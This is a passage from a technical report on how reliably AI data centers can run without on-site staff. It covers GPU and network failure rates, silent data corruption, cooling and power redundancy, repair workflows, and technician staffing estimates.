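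When a GPU malfunctions, Modal drains the whole server, then reinstalls the software or gives up the server. It doesn't try to reset the GPU, because resets are complicated and often don't help. Modal reports that this approach achieves 99.99 percent GPU uptime. Since Modal can rent another server, its uptime doesn't measure how many GPUs the providers had to replace.

Google Cloud similarly argues that, for large AI workloads on its TPUs, operators should measure the reliability of the whole cluster instead of individual machines. That suits customers who want to know whether their training run will keep going. It is the wrong measure for estimating how long a cluster can run unattended, because spares can keep the cluster running while the number of working chips falls.

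### Wrong answers with no error message

All the counts so far include only faults that somebody or something noticed. They can miss silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error. The check bits in memory protect data only while it is stored. If a defective circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the GPU stores the wrong product with matching check bits, so the check bits don't reveal the error.

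During training, the GPUs exchange results at every step, so a wrong number from one of them can spread to all the others. A small error may never stop the run, but a large enough number makes the run produce obvious nonsense and stop, as happened 37 times in Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs.

Errors are also hard to notice in a finished model. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models*, examined how language models behave when random bits flip. Tasks that needed more complex reasoning suffered more. Overall accuracy scores could make a model look resilient even when its text had become significantly worse. An automatic check that relied on those scores might therefore leave a faulty GPU in service.

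Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, which is one per 400 GPU-years. This is a minimum, since it includes only the cases that Meta noticed. To see what it could mean for an unattended facility, suppose that each of the six came from a different GPU with a permanent defect and that the rate stays the same. Suppose also that automatic tests find 70 percent of these GPUs, the detection rate that ByteDance reported for NVIDIA's diagnostic tool, and never find the rest. After five years, the share of GPUs that are defective and still in use would be

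$$0.0025 \times 5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.4\%.$$

A model copy running on 72 GPUs would have about a 23 percent chance of including at least one defective GPU, so defects in 0.4 percent of the GPUs could affect the output of nearly a quarter of the copies.

The inputs to this estimate are rough, and the assumption that the tests never find the remaining GPUs is pessimistic. An operator could run a sample of requests on two copies of the model and compare the answers. Checking every request this way would halve the capacity, but over several years even a small sample should reveal a GPU that is often wrong. A GPU that is wrong only rarely, or only at certain temperatures, might still go undetected. Software that identifies a bad GPU can then stop using it without anyone visiting the building. Silent corruption therefore makes unattended running harder mostly because it requires better testing,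 and because some GPUs that seem to work may be producing bad results.

### Ageing after the third year

Delta clearly shows the early part of the bathtub curve. During testing, the system had a critical error every 0.15 hours on average. Once the A100s were in regular operation, the average gap between errors grew to 1.4 hours. After that, Cui and colleagues found no clear trend over the 895 days.

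This is not evidence that GPUs don't wear out. A reset or a software change can fix most of the kinds of errors recorded, and these need not become more common as the hardware ages. Replacements would be a better indicator of wear, but four are too few to reveal a trend. The period was also short, at 895 days, or just under two and a half years.

There are physical reasons to expect the rate to rise eventually. GPUs expand and contract as they heat and cool, and Cui and colleagues name contact failures from these cycles as a common reason for a GPU to drop off the bus. Memory has a limited stock of spare rows, and every repair uses one up. Failures may also start suddenly, as on the older supercomputer Titan, where GPUs began to fail in large numbers after some years of normal operation.

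The oldest A100s are now about six years old, so operators could know more than they have published. But operators have good economic reasons to replace old GPUs with faster ones before many wear out. As with the hard drives that Backblaze retires early, this would leave little data on failure rates late in a GPU's life. Any estimate of how long a cluster could run unattended beyond about three years therefore has to assume a failure rate that these field studies did not measure.

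### Errors, interruptions and replacements compared

The table converts the main counts to events per GPU-year. For Delta, an interruption is a job that failed within 20 seconds of a GPU error. Meta published no count of replaced parts for Llama 3, so its entry under replacements is the upper bound for faulty GPUs and their memory.

| Source | GPUs and period | Errors | Interruptions | Replacements |
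|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues (Delta) | 448 A100s, 895 days | 13.5 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| Cui and colleagues (Delta) | 608 H100s, 146 days | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.008 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 10,693 A100s and A40s, 259 to 388 days | Up to 2,500-fold difference between sites | – | – |
| Kokolis and colleagues | About 24,000 A100s, 11 months | – | 0.3 to 1.1 | – |
| Llama 3 training run | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | – | 0.17 | At most 0.09 |
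| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 B200s, 55 days | – | 0.22 (all recorded failures) | – |

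## Failures in network links, cooling and power equipment

A failed GPU usually takes its whole server out of service, but a failed switch, pump or circuit breaker can idle dozens or even thousands of working GPUs. Designers protect much of this shared equipment with spares that take over automatically. Technicians then have to replace the failed unit before the spare fails too, or the outage will happen anyway.

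### Transceivers, cables and flapping links

The laser in an optical transceiver slowly dims. The module compensates by driving the laser with more current, which heats it and speeds up the wear. Eventually the light is too weak for the receiver to read reliably. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) assumes that lasers account for about 40 percent of module failures. The rest would come from the module's other electronics and its connections.

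Many optical faults can be fixed without replacing a part. Dirt on the end of a fiber blocks some of the light, and a technician can unplug the fiber and clean it. A transceiver that isn't fully seated may only need to be pushed in, which makes this one of the repairs that robots are more likely to do.

A flapping link drops out and comes back, often repeatedly and within milliseconds. According to Kohli and Teissier, one cause is a dust particle drifting through the light path inside a pluggable module. Most of the harm comes from the delay before the rest of the network reacts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes a common protocol that detects a dead link within 50 milliseconds but starts checking less often after three flaps in 15 seconds, when the link is least stable. Kubernetes, a widely used program for assigning work to servers, waits 40 seconds before it treats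 a server that has stopped responding as unreachable, and by default another five minutes before it moves the work elsewhere. In data on training jobs that Borrill cites, flapping links caused 3.9 percent of job terminations, and network problems of all kinds caused 20.1 percent.

Borrill also reproduces an industry projection, which assumes that each transceiver flaps once per 300,000 hours and fails permanently once per 10 million hours. A cluster with 100,000 transceivers would then have a flap every three hours and a permanent failure about every four days. (For ten million transceivers, Borrill's text puts permanent failures "every few days" apart, but the same assumptions give one an hour.)

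Measured rates exist for the links at the edge of the network. At the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, Borrill reports, 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their first switch fail each month, and 0.051 percent of those switches crash or have a critical error. For 100,000 links, this comes to

$$100{,}000 \times 0.00057 \times 12 \approx 684 \text{ link failures a year,}$$

or nearly two a day. The number of switches depends on their size. If each one serves 64 of these links, the cluster needs 1,563 switches, and

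$$1{,}563 \times 0.00051 \times 12 \approx 10 \text{ switch failures a year.}$$

Each of the roughly ten switch failures a year disconnects 64 links, for a total of about 610, almost as many as the 684 links lost to their own faults. This total doesn't depend on the assumed switch size, because larger switches disconnect more servers per failure but there are fewer of them. Alibaba limits the damage by connecting each server to two independent switches.

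The industry projection implies about 175 permanent transceiver failures a year on 100,000 links with a transceiver at each end, a quarter of Alibaba's count. Links can also fail because of their fibers, connectors or adapters, and some of Alibaba's failures were probably fixed by cleaning or reseating a connector. Meta attributed 35 interruptions in 54 days of its Llama 3 run to network switches and cables, twice the roughly 17 that Alibaba's link failure rate implies for the same number of GPUs. This difference isn't surprising, because Meta's count includes switches higher up in the network and perhaps some flaps.

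*MCCL* repeats a far more pessimistic estimate, that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first link failure in under half an hour. That estimate assumes an average link life of five years. Alibaba's rate implies an average life of 146 years, or a failure about every 13 hours in a cluster of that size.

If all of Alibaba's link and switch failures were permanent and nobody repaired anything, about 6 percent of servers' links would be out of use after five years. Many crashed switches would presumably work again after a restart, so the loss should be smaller, at least until the lasers start to wear out in large numbers. At the upper-bound failure rate from the Llama 3 run, faults in GPUs and their memory would put more than a third of the GPUs out of use over the same five years.

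Some links slow down without disconnecting. Borrill describes how the connection between a GPU and its server can fall back to its oldest speed setting, about 13 times slower, without logging an error. *MCCL* cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion, while those caused by faulty hardware can last much longer. In an unattended cluster, a hardware slowdown would last until software detected it and stopped using the link.

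Newer switches place the optics in the same package as the switch chip. Kohli and Teissier report that Meta's links ran about five times as long between failures with this design as with pluggable modules. In another test, Meta and Broadcom ran such optics for more than a million device-hours without a link flap. At the projection's rate of one flap per 300,000 hours, the test would have had about three flaps on average, with a 4 percent chance of none.

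The drawback is that technicians can't replace the optics separately, so a permanent fault may mean losing the whole package. This matters little in an unattended cluster, where nobody could swap a pluggable module either. Manufacturers can also build spare lasers into the package. Kohli and Teissier, who argue for a type of laser that suits this approach, calculate that adding 10 percent more lasers to a 512-laser array would cut its failure rate by about 90 percent.

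### The copper backplane in 72-GPU racks

In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, NVLink signals travel through a copper backplane, a fixed block at the rear that the trays plug into. It contains more than 5,000 cables with a total length of 3.2 kilometers. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025), Patel and Nishball reported that the GB200's backplane was still unreliable after a long burn-in, a trial run under load meant to expose early defects. No laboratory had yet completed a very large training run on these racks, which Patel and Nishball blamed on immature software as well as the hardware.

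By November, every provider that ran the racks at scale had reported backplane problems to Nanos, Nishball and Shen (*ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, 2025). NVIDIA blamed a firmware bug that made NVLink connections lose synchronization over time, and was releasing a fix that month. Nanos and colleagues expected the fix to help but believed serious hardware faults remained. Google, Amazon and Meta had all installed a variant that joins two half-size racks with 168 extra cables. This variant had further trouble because the signal degrades over the longer distance.

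The share of the problems caused by firmware matters for unattended running, because an operator can install firmware remotely but someone has to go to the rack to replace a backplane.

According to Nanos and colleagues, returning a rack to service after a backplane replacement takes nine hours to several days. Technicians first line up the connectors of all the trays with the new backplane. Operators then install matching firmware on the 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, start the switches and let each link tune its signal to the copper. After that, they reinstall the operating systems, reconnect the rack to the wider network and run everything under load. If some links still fail, technicians reseat or swap parts and the process starts again.

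Much of the repair effort goes into identifying the right part to replace. A single dead link suggests a bad pin or wire. If all the links of one GPU are dead, the fault is probably in that GPU or its wiring. If all the links of a tray are dead, the fault is probably in the tray or its slot. Scattered failures across the rack suggest a fault in the backplane. Software can recognize these patterns, but technicians may confirm the diagnosis by swapping two trays and checking whether the fault moves with the tray.

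Uptime guarantees give a rough idea of what providers expect. Some providers promised 99 percent uptime for each tray but only 95 percent for the rack, even though a rack counted as working when 16 of its 18 trays were up. A 95 percent guarantee allows about 18 days of downtime a year. The best providers offered 99 percent for the whole rack, which allows about 88 hours a year, enough for nine of the shortest backplane repairs or one that takes three days.

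CoreWeave, which sells these racks as a service, claims in *Building for What's Next* (2025) that it consistently achieves this 99 percent and now resolves in minutes faults that used to cause outages of several days. Resolving a fault here presumably means isolating it and switching to healthy hardware, since nobody can install and test a new backplane in minutes.

Accounts from 2026 focus on NVIDIA's next rack, and measured failure rates for racks in service remain scarce. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that cables inside the compute trays were the main point of failure in assembling the GB200 and GB300. The Vera Rubin trays have no internal cables, which NVIDIA says cuts a tray's assembly time from two hours to five minutes. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture* reports NVIDIA's claim that assembly and servicing are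 up to 18 times faster than with Blackwell racks. The new rack still has an NVLink backplane, with the same kind of connectors at the back of each tray. Fewer cables should mean fewer faults, but faster servicing helps only if someone is there to service the racks.

### Coolant, leaks and clogged channels

Cold plates, the metal plates that cool the GPUs, contain coolant channels roughly a tenth of a millimeter wide. Facility water carries the heat from the coolant distribution unit to the outdoors, where fans blow air over coils full of warm water or cooling towers evaporate part of the water. On hot days many sites also need chillers, which work like large refrigerators.

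Cooling failures affect more GPUs the farther they occur from the GPU itself. A blocked cold plate affects one or two GPUs, a failed coolant distribution unit can affect up to 576, and a failed outdoor plant affects the whole building.

Leaks tend to start where parts join. Rubber seals harden with age, hoses work loose, and the couplings that let technicians unplug a tray can drip. Coolant conducts electricity well enough to short out a circuit board, so racks have leak sensors that cut the power or close a valve. The shutdown is automatic, but the tray or rack stays off until someone replaces the seal. Very small leaks cause damage more slowly. If a loop has 20 liters of coolant in reserve and loses 50 milliliters a day, the reserve lasts 400 days. After that, the pressure falls and the pumps begin to draw in air.

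The channels are so narrow that debris from installation, corrosion products or a film of bacteria can clog them. The usual coolant is water with about a quarter propylene glycol, which slows bacterial growth, plus additives that protect the metal. The additives break down over time, so staff test the coolant and top it up. Filters catch particles before they reach the cold plates. If staff don't change a filter, it gradually clogs, and the pumps have to work harder to push the same amount of coolant through. The first visible symptom may be GPUs that run hot and slow down.

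Simple physics shows how much a rack depends on constant flow. To remove 120 kilowatts with coolant that warms by 10°C on its way through, a rack needs

$$\frac{120{,}000 \text{ W}}{3{,}900 \text{ J/(kg °C)} \times 10 \text{ °C}} \approx 3.1 \text{ kg/s,}$$

or about three liters a second. If the facility water stops but the pumps keep running, about 180 liters of extra coolant would absorb the rack's heat for one minute at the cost of another 10°C.

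If the pumps stop, only the cold plate and the coolant already in it can absorb the chip's heat. Assuming that together they absorb 400 joules per degree, a 1,200-watt GB200 chip heats them by 3°C per second and uses up a 30-degree margin in ten seconds. A Rubin chip at its maximum of 2,300 watts would take about five seconds. These estimates are optimistic because the chip itself heats up faster than the metal around it, although Vertiv's figure of under a second looks pessimistic. Overheating chips slow down and then switch off, so a brief loss of flow interrupts the work but usually causes no damage. An automatic restart is possible if the flow returns, but the racks stay off if the pumps have failed permanently.

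### How long a spare pump helps if nobody repairs the first

Engineers call the usual single spare pump N+1 redundancy. Suppose a loop needs $n$ pumps for its full heat load and has $n+1$, all of them running. Each pump fails independently at rate $m$, and nobody repairs it. Any of the $n+1$ pumps can fail first, which on average happens after $1/((n+1)m)$. The loop then has no spare. The next failure, after a further $1/(nm)$ on average, leaves it with too few pumps, so the mean time to losing the loop is

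$$\frac{1}{(n+1)m} + \frac{1}{nm}.$$

At an illustrative failure rate of 0.1 per pump per year, a system that needs four pumps and has five would last an average of $2 + 2.5 = 4.5$ years. With no spare it would last 2.5 years, so the fifth pump adds only two years.

With repairs, the same spare is worth vastly more. If a technician always replaces a failed pump within a day, the loop fails only when a second pump breaks during that day. The mean time to losing the loop becomes roughly

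$$\frac{1}{(n+1)m \times nm \times d} = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.4 \times \frac{1}{365}} \approx 1{,}800 \text{ years,}$$

where $d$ is the repair time in years. No real loop would last that long, because a power cut or contaminated coolant can stop all the pumps together. But the comparison explains why a data center can have an excellent cooling record and still depend heavily on its technicians. An uptime figure from a staffed site mostly reflects how rarely two pumps fail within one repair period.

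At the illustrative rate, a facility with many such loops would lose 7 percent of them within one year and 65 percent within five. If pumps failed only a fifth as often, the five-year loss would be 7 percent. The pump failure rate therefore determines whether cooling failures are a minor problem for an unattended facility or the main reason it stops operating, and a rate taken from well-maintained pumps would probably be too low.

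Each added spare extends the time to failure by less than the one before. A GB200 rack can run on four of its eight power shelves. If each shelf failed at the same rate of 0.1 a year, the rack would drop below full power after 8.8 years on average, only about twice as long as the pump loop lasts with its single spare.

Running at lower power also makes the cooling loop last longer. If the operator reduces the load so that three pumps are enough, the five-pump loop can lose two and keep running, and its mean life rises from 4.5 to 7.8 years. The racks compute more slowly, but many chips are more efficient below their maximum power, so computing output usually falls by a smaller percentage than electricity use.

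### Load swings and worn-out power equipment

Electricity travels from the grid to the racks through transformers, switchgear (the breakers and switches that route power and cut off faults) and battery units. As with cooling, equipment farther from the racks serves more GPUs. A failed power supply normally affects one server or a fraction of a rack's capacity, while a fault in the main switchgear can black out an entire hall.

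The capacitors in power supplies dry out with heat and age, and batteries lose capacity. Breakers can jam, and loose connections can overheat. Generators sometimes fail to start because the fuel is stale or the starter battery is flat.

In the Llama 3 record, power supplies caused three interruptions in about 300 server-years, or roughly 1 percent per server-year. The actual failure rate is probably higher, because servers normally have spare power supplies that keep them running when one fails.

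A newer problem is that the power draw of large training jobs rises and falls sharply. The GPUs work in step, so they all draw full power while calculating and much less while waiting for one another's results. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that these swings make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. The founder of a microgrid company told Malik that half the load of a gigawatt data center can switch on and off every few seconds. Another executive described spikes of up to 50 percent above design capacity.

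Batteries installed to smooth the load have had some of the shortest lives. They have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises on data center reliability, and others who work with operators. Several people told Malik that cranks had broken off in small gas engines. The head of a hydrogen power company reported cracked turbines at small British data centers. Worn or cracked equipment can cause an arc flash, in which current jumps between conductors and may damage the chips.

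Two of the most dramatic claims each come from a single unnamed person. One is that gas turbines cracked at Colossus, xAI's computing site in Memphis. The other is that some data centers are running only about 80 percent of the time, which would mean 73 days of downtime a year.

Malik interviewed more than three dozen people, and almost all of them said the physical stress was evident. Some of those quoted sell equipment that smooths power demand, so they have a reason to emphasize the danger, but the accounts come from enough different parts of the industry to make early wear credible. The article gives no failure rates, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many batteries will fail in a year. It suggests only that a maker's rated lifetime may be far too optimistic for a site that trains large models.

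The remedies for power swings differ in how much labor they need. Extra batteries and flywheels absorb the swings but need maintenance. Operators can instead keep the load level by running meaningless arithmetic on idle GPUs, which wastes electricity but requires no on-site staff. A facility that only served trained models would have less of a problem, since its many copies answer requests at different times and their swings should partly cancel out.

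### Scheduled upkeep

Much of the work on cooling and power equipment takes place before anything breaks.

| Equipment | Routine work | Likely result of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant loops | Change filters, test and top up coolant | Flow falls and chips slow down |
| Outdoor cooling | Clean coils, treat water, replace fan bearings | Capacity shrinks, first on hot days |
| Backup batteries | Test capacity, replace worn batteries | Power fails in the next grid outage |
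| Generators | Run under load, refresh fuel and oil | The generator may not start |
| Switchgear | Exercise breakers, look for hot connections | Breakers jam or connections burn out |
| Fiber connections | Clean and reseat | More links flap or stay down |

Backup equipment can be dead for a long time without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby generator develops a fault at an illustrative rate of 0.1 a year. If staff test it every month and fix what they find, a fault goes undetected for half a month on average, and the chance that the generator is out of order at any given moment is about

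$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{24} \approx 0.4\%.$$

After five years without maintenance, the chance is $1 - \exp(-0.5)$, or 39 percent. Software can't change the fuel filter, but it can start the generator each month and record the result, so the operator at least knows what to expect in an outage.

Lead-acid batteries typically last three to five years before they need replacing, and lithium-ion batteries about ten, though heavy load swings may shorten either lifespan. Sites that burn gas to generate their own electricity need human maintenance much sooner, because an engine in constant use needs fresh oil and spark plugs at regular intervals.

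## What data center technicians do and how many are needed

After construction, a large AI data center employs from a few dozen to about a thousand people. Some replace failed GPUs, while others maintain the cooling and power equipment, manage spare parts or guard the gates. Repairs take fewer people than you might expect from the number of failures, because automated tests and waiting take up most of the time between a failure and the machine's return to service.

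### One failed GPU, from alert to return to service

If one of the four GPUs in a GB300 tray develops a permanent fault, monitoring software takes the tray out of service and opens a repair ticket. Reinstalling software or swapping a part can erase evidence of the fault, so that evidence has to go into the ticket first. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), a paper about Meta's own network adapter, describes software that collects diagnostic logs as soon as a repair of the adapter begins and attaches them to the ticket. Because several servers share each adapter, the software limits the repair to the affected server's portion and takes the whole adapter out of use only if the logs indicate a fault in its power supply or transceiver.

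The software then drains the machine. Cui and colleagues report that draining, servicing and rebooting a machine on the Delta supercomputer could take up to 48 hours.

The stress tests and the diagnosis come next. The obvious diagnosis is often wrong. When several GPUs disappeared from a server at once at Google, 76 percent of HardwareDx's recommendations concerned PCIe, the internal connection between the GPUs and the CPUs, and only 8.5 percent concerned the GPUs themselves. Wen and colleagues also describe servers that had both memory errors and a slow PCIe connection. A faulty memory module was causing both problems, but under its older rules Google ordered a separate repair for each.

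The ticket then waits for a technician. Wen and colleagues say this wait is longer than the tests, which take many hours, but they give no figure.

Removing a liquid-cooled tray is fairly elaborate. Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray* requires a trained technician with eye protection, gloves and a mechanical lift. The technician cuts the power, unplugs the cables, slides the tray onto the lift and caps its NVLink connectors and coolant couplings. The technician then blows the coolant out with compressed air, which takes about five minutes, fills the empty channels with pressurized nitrogen and writes the pressure on a tag. Before the tray goes back to Lenovo, the technician removes its storage drives.

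A replacement tray arrives filled with nitrogen, and a large drop in pressure would indicate a leak. According to Lenovo's *Install a compute tray to the rack*, the technician pumps in coolant until no more bubbles appear, then opens and closes a valve several times to force out trapped air. If any connector is damaged or dirty, the technician must not use the tray. Once the air is out, the technician slides the tray into the rack and reconnects the cables, and the stress tests start again.

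Published times for these steps are patchy. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the only detailed estimate of hands-on time, and it is for robots doing repairs in space. It assumes 0.75 to 1.7 hours to replace a computing module, 2.5 to 6.5 hours for a battery or power converter, and 4 to 10.5 hours for a pump or valve. These are planning values that assume the hardware suits robots and the swap works the first time.

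| Stage | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Finish other jobs, service and reboot the machine | Up to 48 hours | Delta |
| Run stress tests | Many hours, repeated after each repair | Google |
| Wait for a technician | Longer than the tests | Google |
| Replace the computing module | 0.75 to 1.7 hours | Planning value for robots in orbit |
| Blow the coolant out of the old tray | About 5 minutes | Lenovo |

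If these figures are at all representative, a technician works on the machine for an hour or two during an outage that lasts a day or more. Hiring more technicians would shorten the wait, but each repair would still take the same labor.

### Who does which work

Technicians who swap a tray are often not allowed to repair the parts inside it. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* has replacement chapters for fans, memory modules, network cards, drives and the motherboard tray. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual*, for the newer rack, has them only for power supplies, the modules that manage the power shelves, and cache drives. Other repairs presumably fall to NVIDIA or its service partners. Replacing a GPU board also takes special equipment. For a related four-GPU board, Lenovo lists a removal fixture, an installation jig, a torque wrench and a carrier that keeps the water loop from bending.

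| Trade | Routine work | Work that needs judgment or a license |
|---|---|---|
| Server technicians | Reseat and swap trays, drives and power supplies | Diagnose machines that keep failing after repairs |
| Network and fiber technicians | Clean, reseat and replace cables and transceivers | Trace faults that come and go |
| Electricians and electrical engineers | Inspect equipment, test batteries and generators | Operate high-voltage switchgear, rewire circuits |
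| Mechanics and cooling engineers | Change filters, test and top up coolant | Repair chillers, find the cause of low flow |
| Vendor field staff | Replace parts under warranty | Replace GPU boards and rack backplanes |
| Security staff | Check badges, escort visitors | Respond to alarms and intruders |
| Parts and logistics staff | Receive, store and ship parts | Decide how many spares to keep |

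The jobs that require a license are mostly on the building side. Most US states license electricians, and federal rules require a certificate for anyone who opens a chiller's refrigerant circuit. Server technicians need no license and can learn the job fairly quickly. *Tech companies enlist colleges to help them train data center workers* (Valley, 2026) describes a man in Oregon who started a community college course in September 2025. Amazon hired him the next spring, while he was still studying, and he had his certificate by June.

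Software has already taken over much of the simplest work. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that Facebook's automatic repair program fixed 99.7 percent of failures in the switches that connect the servers in a rack and 75 percent of those in the core network, while human technicians investigated the rest. Software seems to be taking over diagnosis too. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) relates a Meta employee's complaint to WIRED that the company now wants "smart hands" who can follow an AI's instructions. An unattended site could keep this kind of software, but it would have no one to carry out the instructions or handle the cases that the software can't solve.

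Lenovo's instructions allow four packed trays to a pallet, so a cluster that replaced 25 trays a day would ship more than six pallets daily and receive as many. If each tray spent an illustrative 30 days in transit and repair, about 750 trays would be away at any time, and the operator would need that many spares. If parts stopped arriving, technicians could reseat connectors and salvage components from other broken trays, but they would eventually run out of trays they could fix in these ways.

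### Staff per megawatt

Operators rarely publish how many technicians work at a site. They announce total jobs, usually to win over a town or qualify for a tax break, and often count permanent staff together with construction crews that leave after a year or two.

Project Clay, a 60-megawatt AI data center in Texas, provides the clearest staffing ratio. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) reports 24 permanent jobs, or 0.4 per megawatt, and about 300 construction jobs. The site will not open until spring 2027, so the 24 jobs are a forecast. That figure may also leave out server technicians whom the tenant, an AI cloud company, employs directly.

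Estimates for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, differ enormously. Quartz (2026) reports that Lancium, the site's main developer, promised to create at least 57 permanent jobs in return for limits on its taxable property value. But Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, writes that Oracle's AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people as they grow. Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle. DatacenterDynamics gives the planned size of the Abilene campus as 1.2 gigawatts, so the two figures work out to

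$$\frac{57}{1{,}200} \approx 0.05 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}200} \approx 0.8 \text{ people per megawatt.}$$

Neither figure is a count of people at work. The lower one, 57, is a legal minimum, and a developer has reason to promise a number it is sure to meet. Texas closed that tax program to new agreements at the end of 2022, so Lancium presumably settled on 57 before the site became an AI project. The local development corporation expected about 100 skilled jobs from the first phase, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Oracle's figure includes security guards and warehouse staff as well as technicians, and Oracle was using it to persuade communities that data centers bring jobs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that half the planned capacity was running in April 2026, so the campus was still short of its final staffing.

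Other companies' plans mostly fall between these extremes. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) quotes Microsoft as expecting "hundreds" of long-term jobs at its planned 2-gigawatt site in Pecos, Texas, which is fewer than 0.5 per megawatt. *A 5-week course and a guaranteed job* (Munis, 2026) gives a figure of 500 permanent jobs for Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

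| Site | Permanent staff | Construction workers | Permanent staff per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Clay, Texas | 24 | About 300 | 0.4 |
| Abilene, legal minimum | 57 | More than 8,000 so far | 0.05 |
| Abilene, at Oracle's typical staffing | More than 1,000 | More than 8,000 so far | 0.8 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | "Hundreds" | More than 6,000 at peak | Under 0.5 |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | More than 300 | More than 4,000 at peak | – |
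| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 500 | About 5,000 | – |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana (three campuses) | 750 | 2,250 | – |
| Microsoft, La Porte, Indiana | Up to 600 | 2,000 | – |

### How many people 100,000 GPUs need

The failure rate gives a second way to estimate staffing. At 0.09 faults per GPU-year, the upper bound from the Llama 3 run, 100,000 GPUs have 9,000 faults a year, or about 25 a day. Suppose that each takes four hours of hands-on work. This is more than double the 1.7 hours that the orbital plan allows at most for replacing a computing module. The extra time covers the coolant, the packing and some repairs that don't work the first time. If a technician works 1,800 hours a year, the cluster needs

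$$\frac{0.09 \times 100{,}000 \times 4}{1{,}800} = 20 \text{ technicians.}$$

At 1.7 hours per repair the answer is nine, and at eight hours it is 40.

Comparing this with the reported headcounts requires converting GPUs to megawatts. Stargate's sites were to have more than 5 gigawatts for over 2 million chips, according to Built In's *OpenAI, Oracle Add 4.5 GW to Stargate AI Data Center Buildout* (2025). That is about 2.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, so 100,000 GPUs need about 250 megawatts. A site of that size would have 100 permanent staff at Project Clay's ratio, or four for every thousand four-GPU trays, and about 200 at Oracle's. GPU repairs would then occupy between a tenth and a fifth of the workforce.

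Staffing for most of the remaining jobs doesn't depend on how often GPUs fail. Keeping one post filled day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or just under five people. A site that always has four guards and four building engineers on duty needs 39 people for those jobs alone.

Round-the-clock coverage sets a minimum number of technicians. At Delta's H100 replacement rate of 0.8 percent a year, the 100,000 GPUs would need only 800 repairs annually, less than two people's work. But an operator that wants two technicians on site at all hours, because trays are heavy and some faults are urgent, has to employ ten. A site's headcount therefore can't be used to work out its failure rate.

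Cabling work is harder to estimate from failure rates. At Alibaba's rates, 100,000 links would mean about 700 failed links and switches a year, and repairing them at an hour each would take less than half of one person's working time. Yet TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is testing robots that can swap network cables, and that a Meta employee estimated they could take over up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. Large clusters have several links per GPU, and technicians also move cables when they install new equipment, clean connectors or try to locate a fault. Much of this work would disappear at a site that had stopped expanding.

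On the example's assumptions, each technician returns about 450 GPUs to service a year. Employing 20 technicians costs very little compared with the value of the hardware, so operators have had little financial reason to design large clusters that can do without them.

### The shortage of skilled staff

Operators nonetheless struggle to fill these jobs. In the Uptime Institute's annual survey, *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 53 percent of operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent in 2025. The figure was 51 percent in 2024, so the problem has persisted since at least then. The survey also found that 28 percent had lost staff to competing data centers, which shifts the shortage between operators without reducing it.

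The gap in electrical skills has grown the most. In 2026, 38 percent of operators reported one, up from 25 percent in 2023. The same share reported a shortage of junior and mid-level operations staff, and 34 percent were short of mechanical skills. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the shortage to rapid growth and the retirement of experienced staff. Most of the operators they surveyed run conventional data centers, though, and only 24 percent had any racks drawing 30 kilowatts or more, so the survey doesn't measure how short of staff the largest AI sites are.

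Meta opened a training program in June 2026, but its graduates will mostly build data centers. Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* (2026) announces $115 million for the first year, free training and a guaranteed job for every graduate, with pilots in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana and Texas. The course lasts five weeks and leads to a construction credential, and the jobs are with the contractors that build Meta's sites. Meta did not tell Munis how many people it plans to train. In April, Meta (2026) announced a separate four-week course for fiber technicians that is closer to maintenance, since it prepares people for data center jobs as well as construction. It drew 35,000 applications in a week for 1,000 places. Many people evidently want to do this work at entry level, but experienced electricians and engineers take years to train.

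### When staff could not get in

Data center technicians kept working during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it did not show how much a data center depends on them. In March 2020 the US government listed data center staff among the essential workers who should keep going to work. Many operators kept customers and contractors out and postponed maintenance that could wait, but their own technicians went on replacing failed parts. The pandemic mainly affected scheduled upkeep, where a delay of a few months may not cause a failure until much later, if at all. A good test would be a site that ran for months without technicians and recorded each loss.

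A sudden outage can require people on site even when no hardware has broken. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. The engineers' remote tools also stopped working, so the company had to send people to the sites, where physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, flooding disabled the fuel pumps in the basement of a Manhattan building that housed a data center. Generators high in the building still worked but had only hours of diesel left. Staff and customers kept the data center online by carrying fuel up 17 flights of stairs in buckets for days.

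## When many parts fail at the same time

Failure rates in real clusters vary much more than they would if failures were independent. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs averaged 25 independent failures a day, a day with 50 or more would occur about once in 400 years. In the larger of Meta's two research clusters, the failure rate varied sevenfold within a year, partly because a single driver bug affected many servers.

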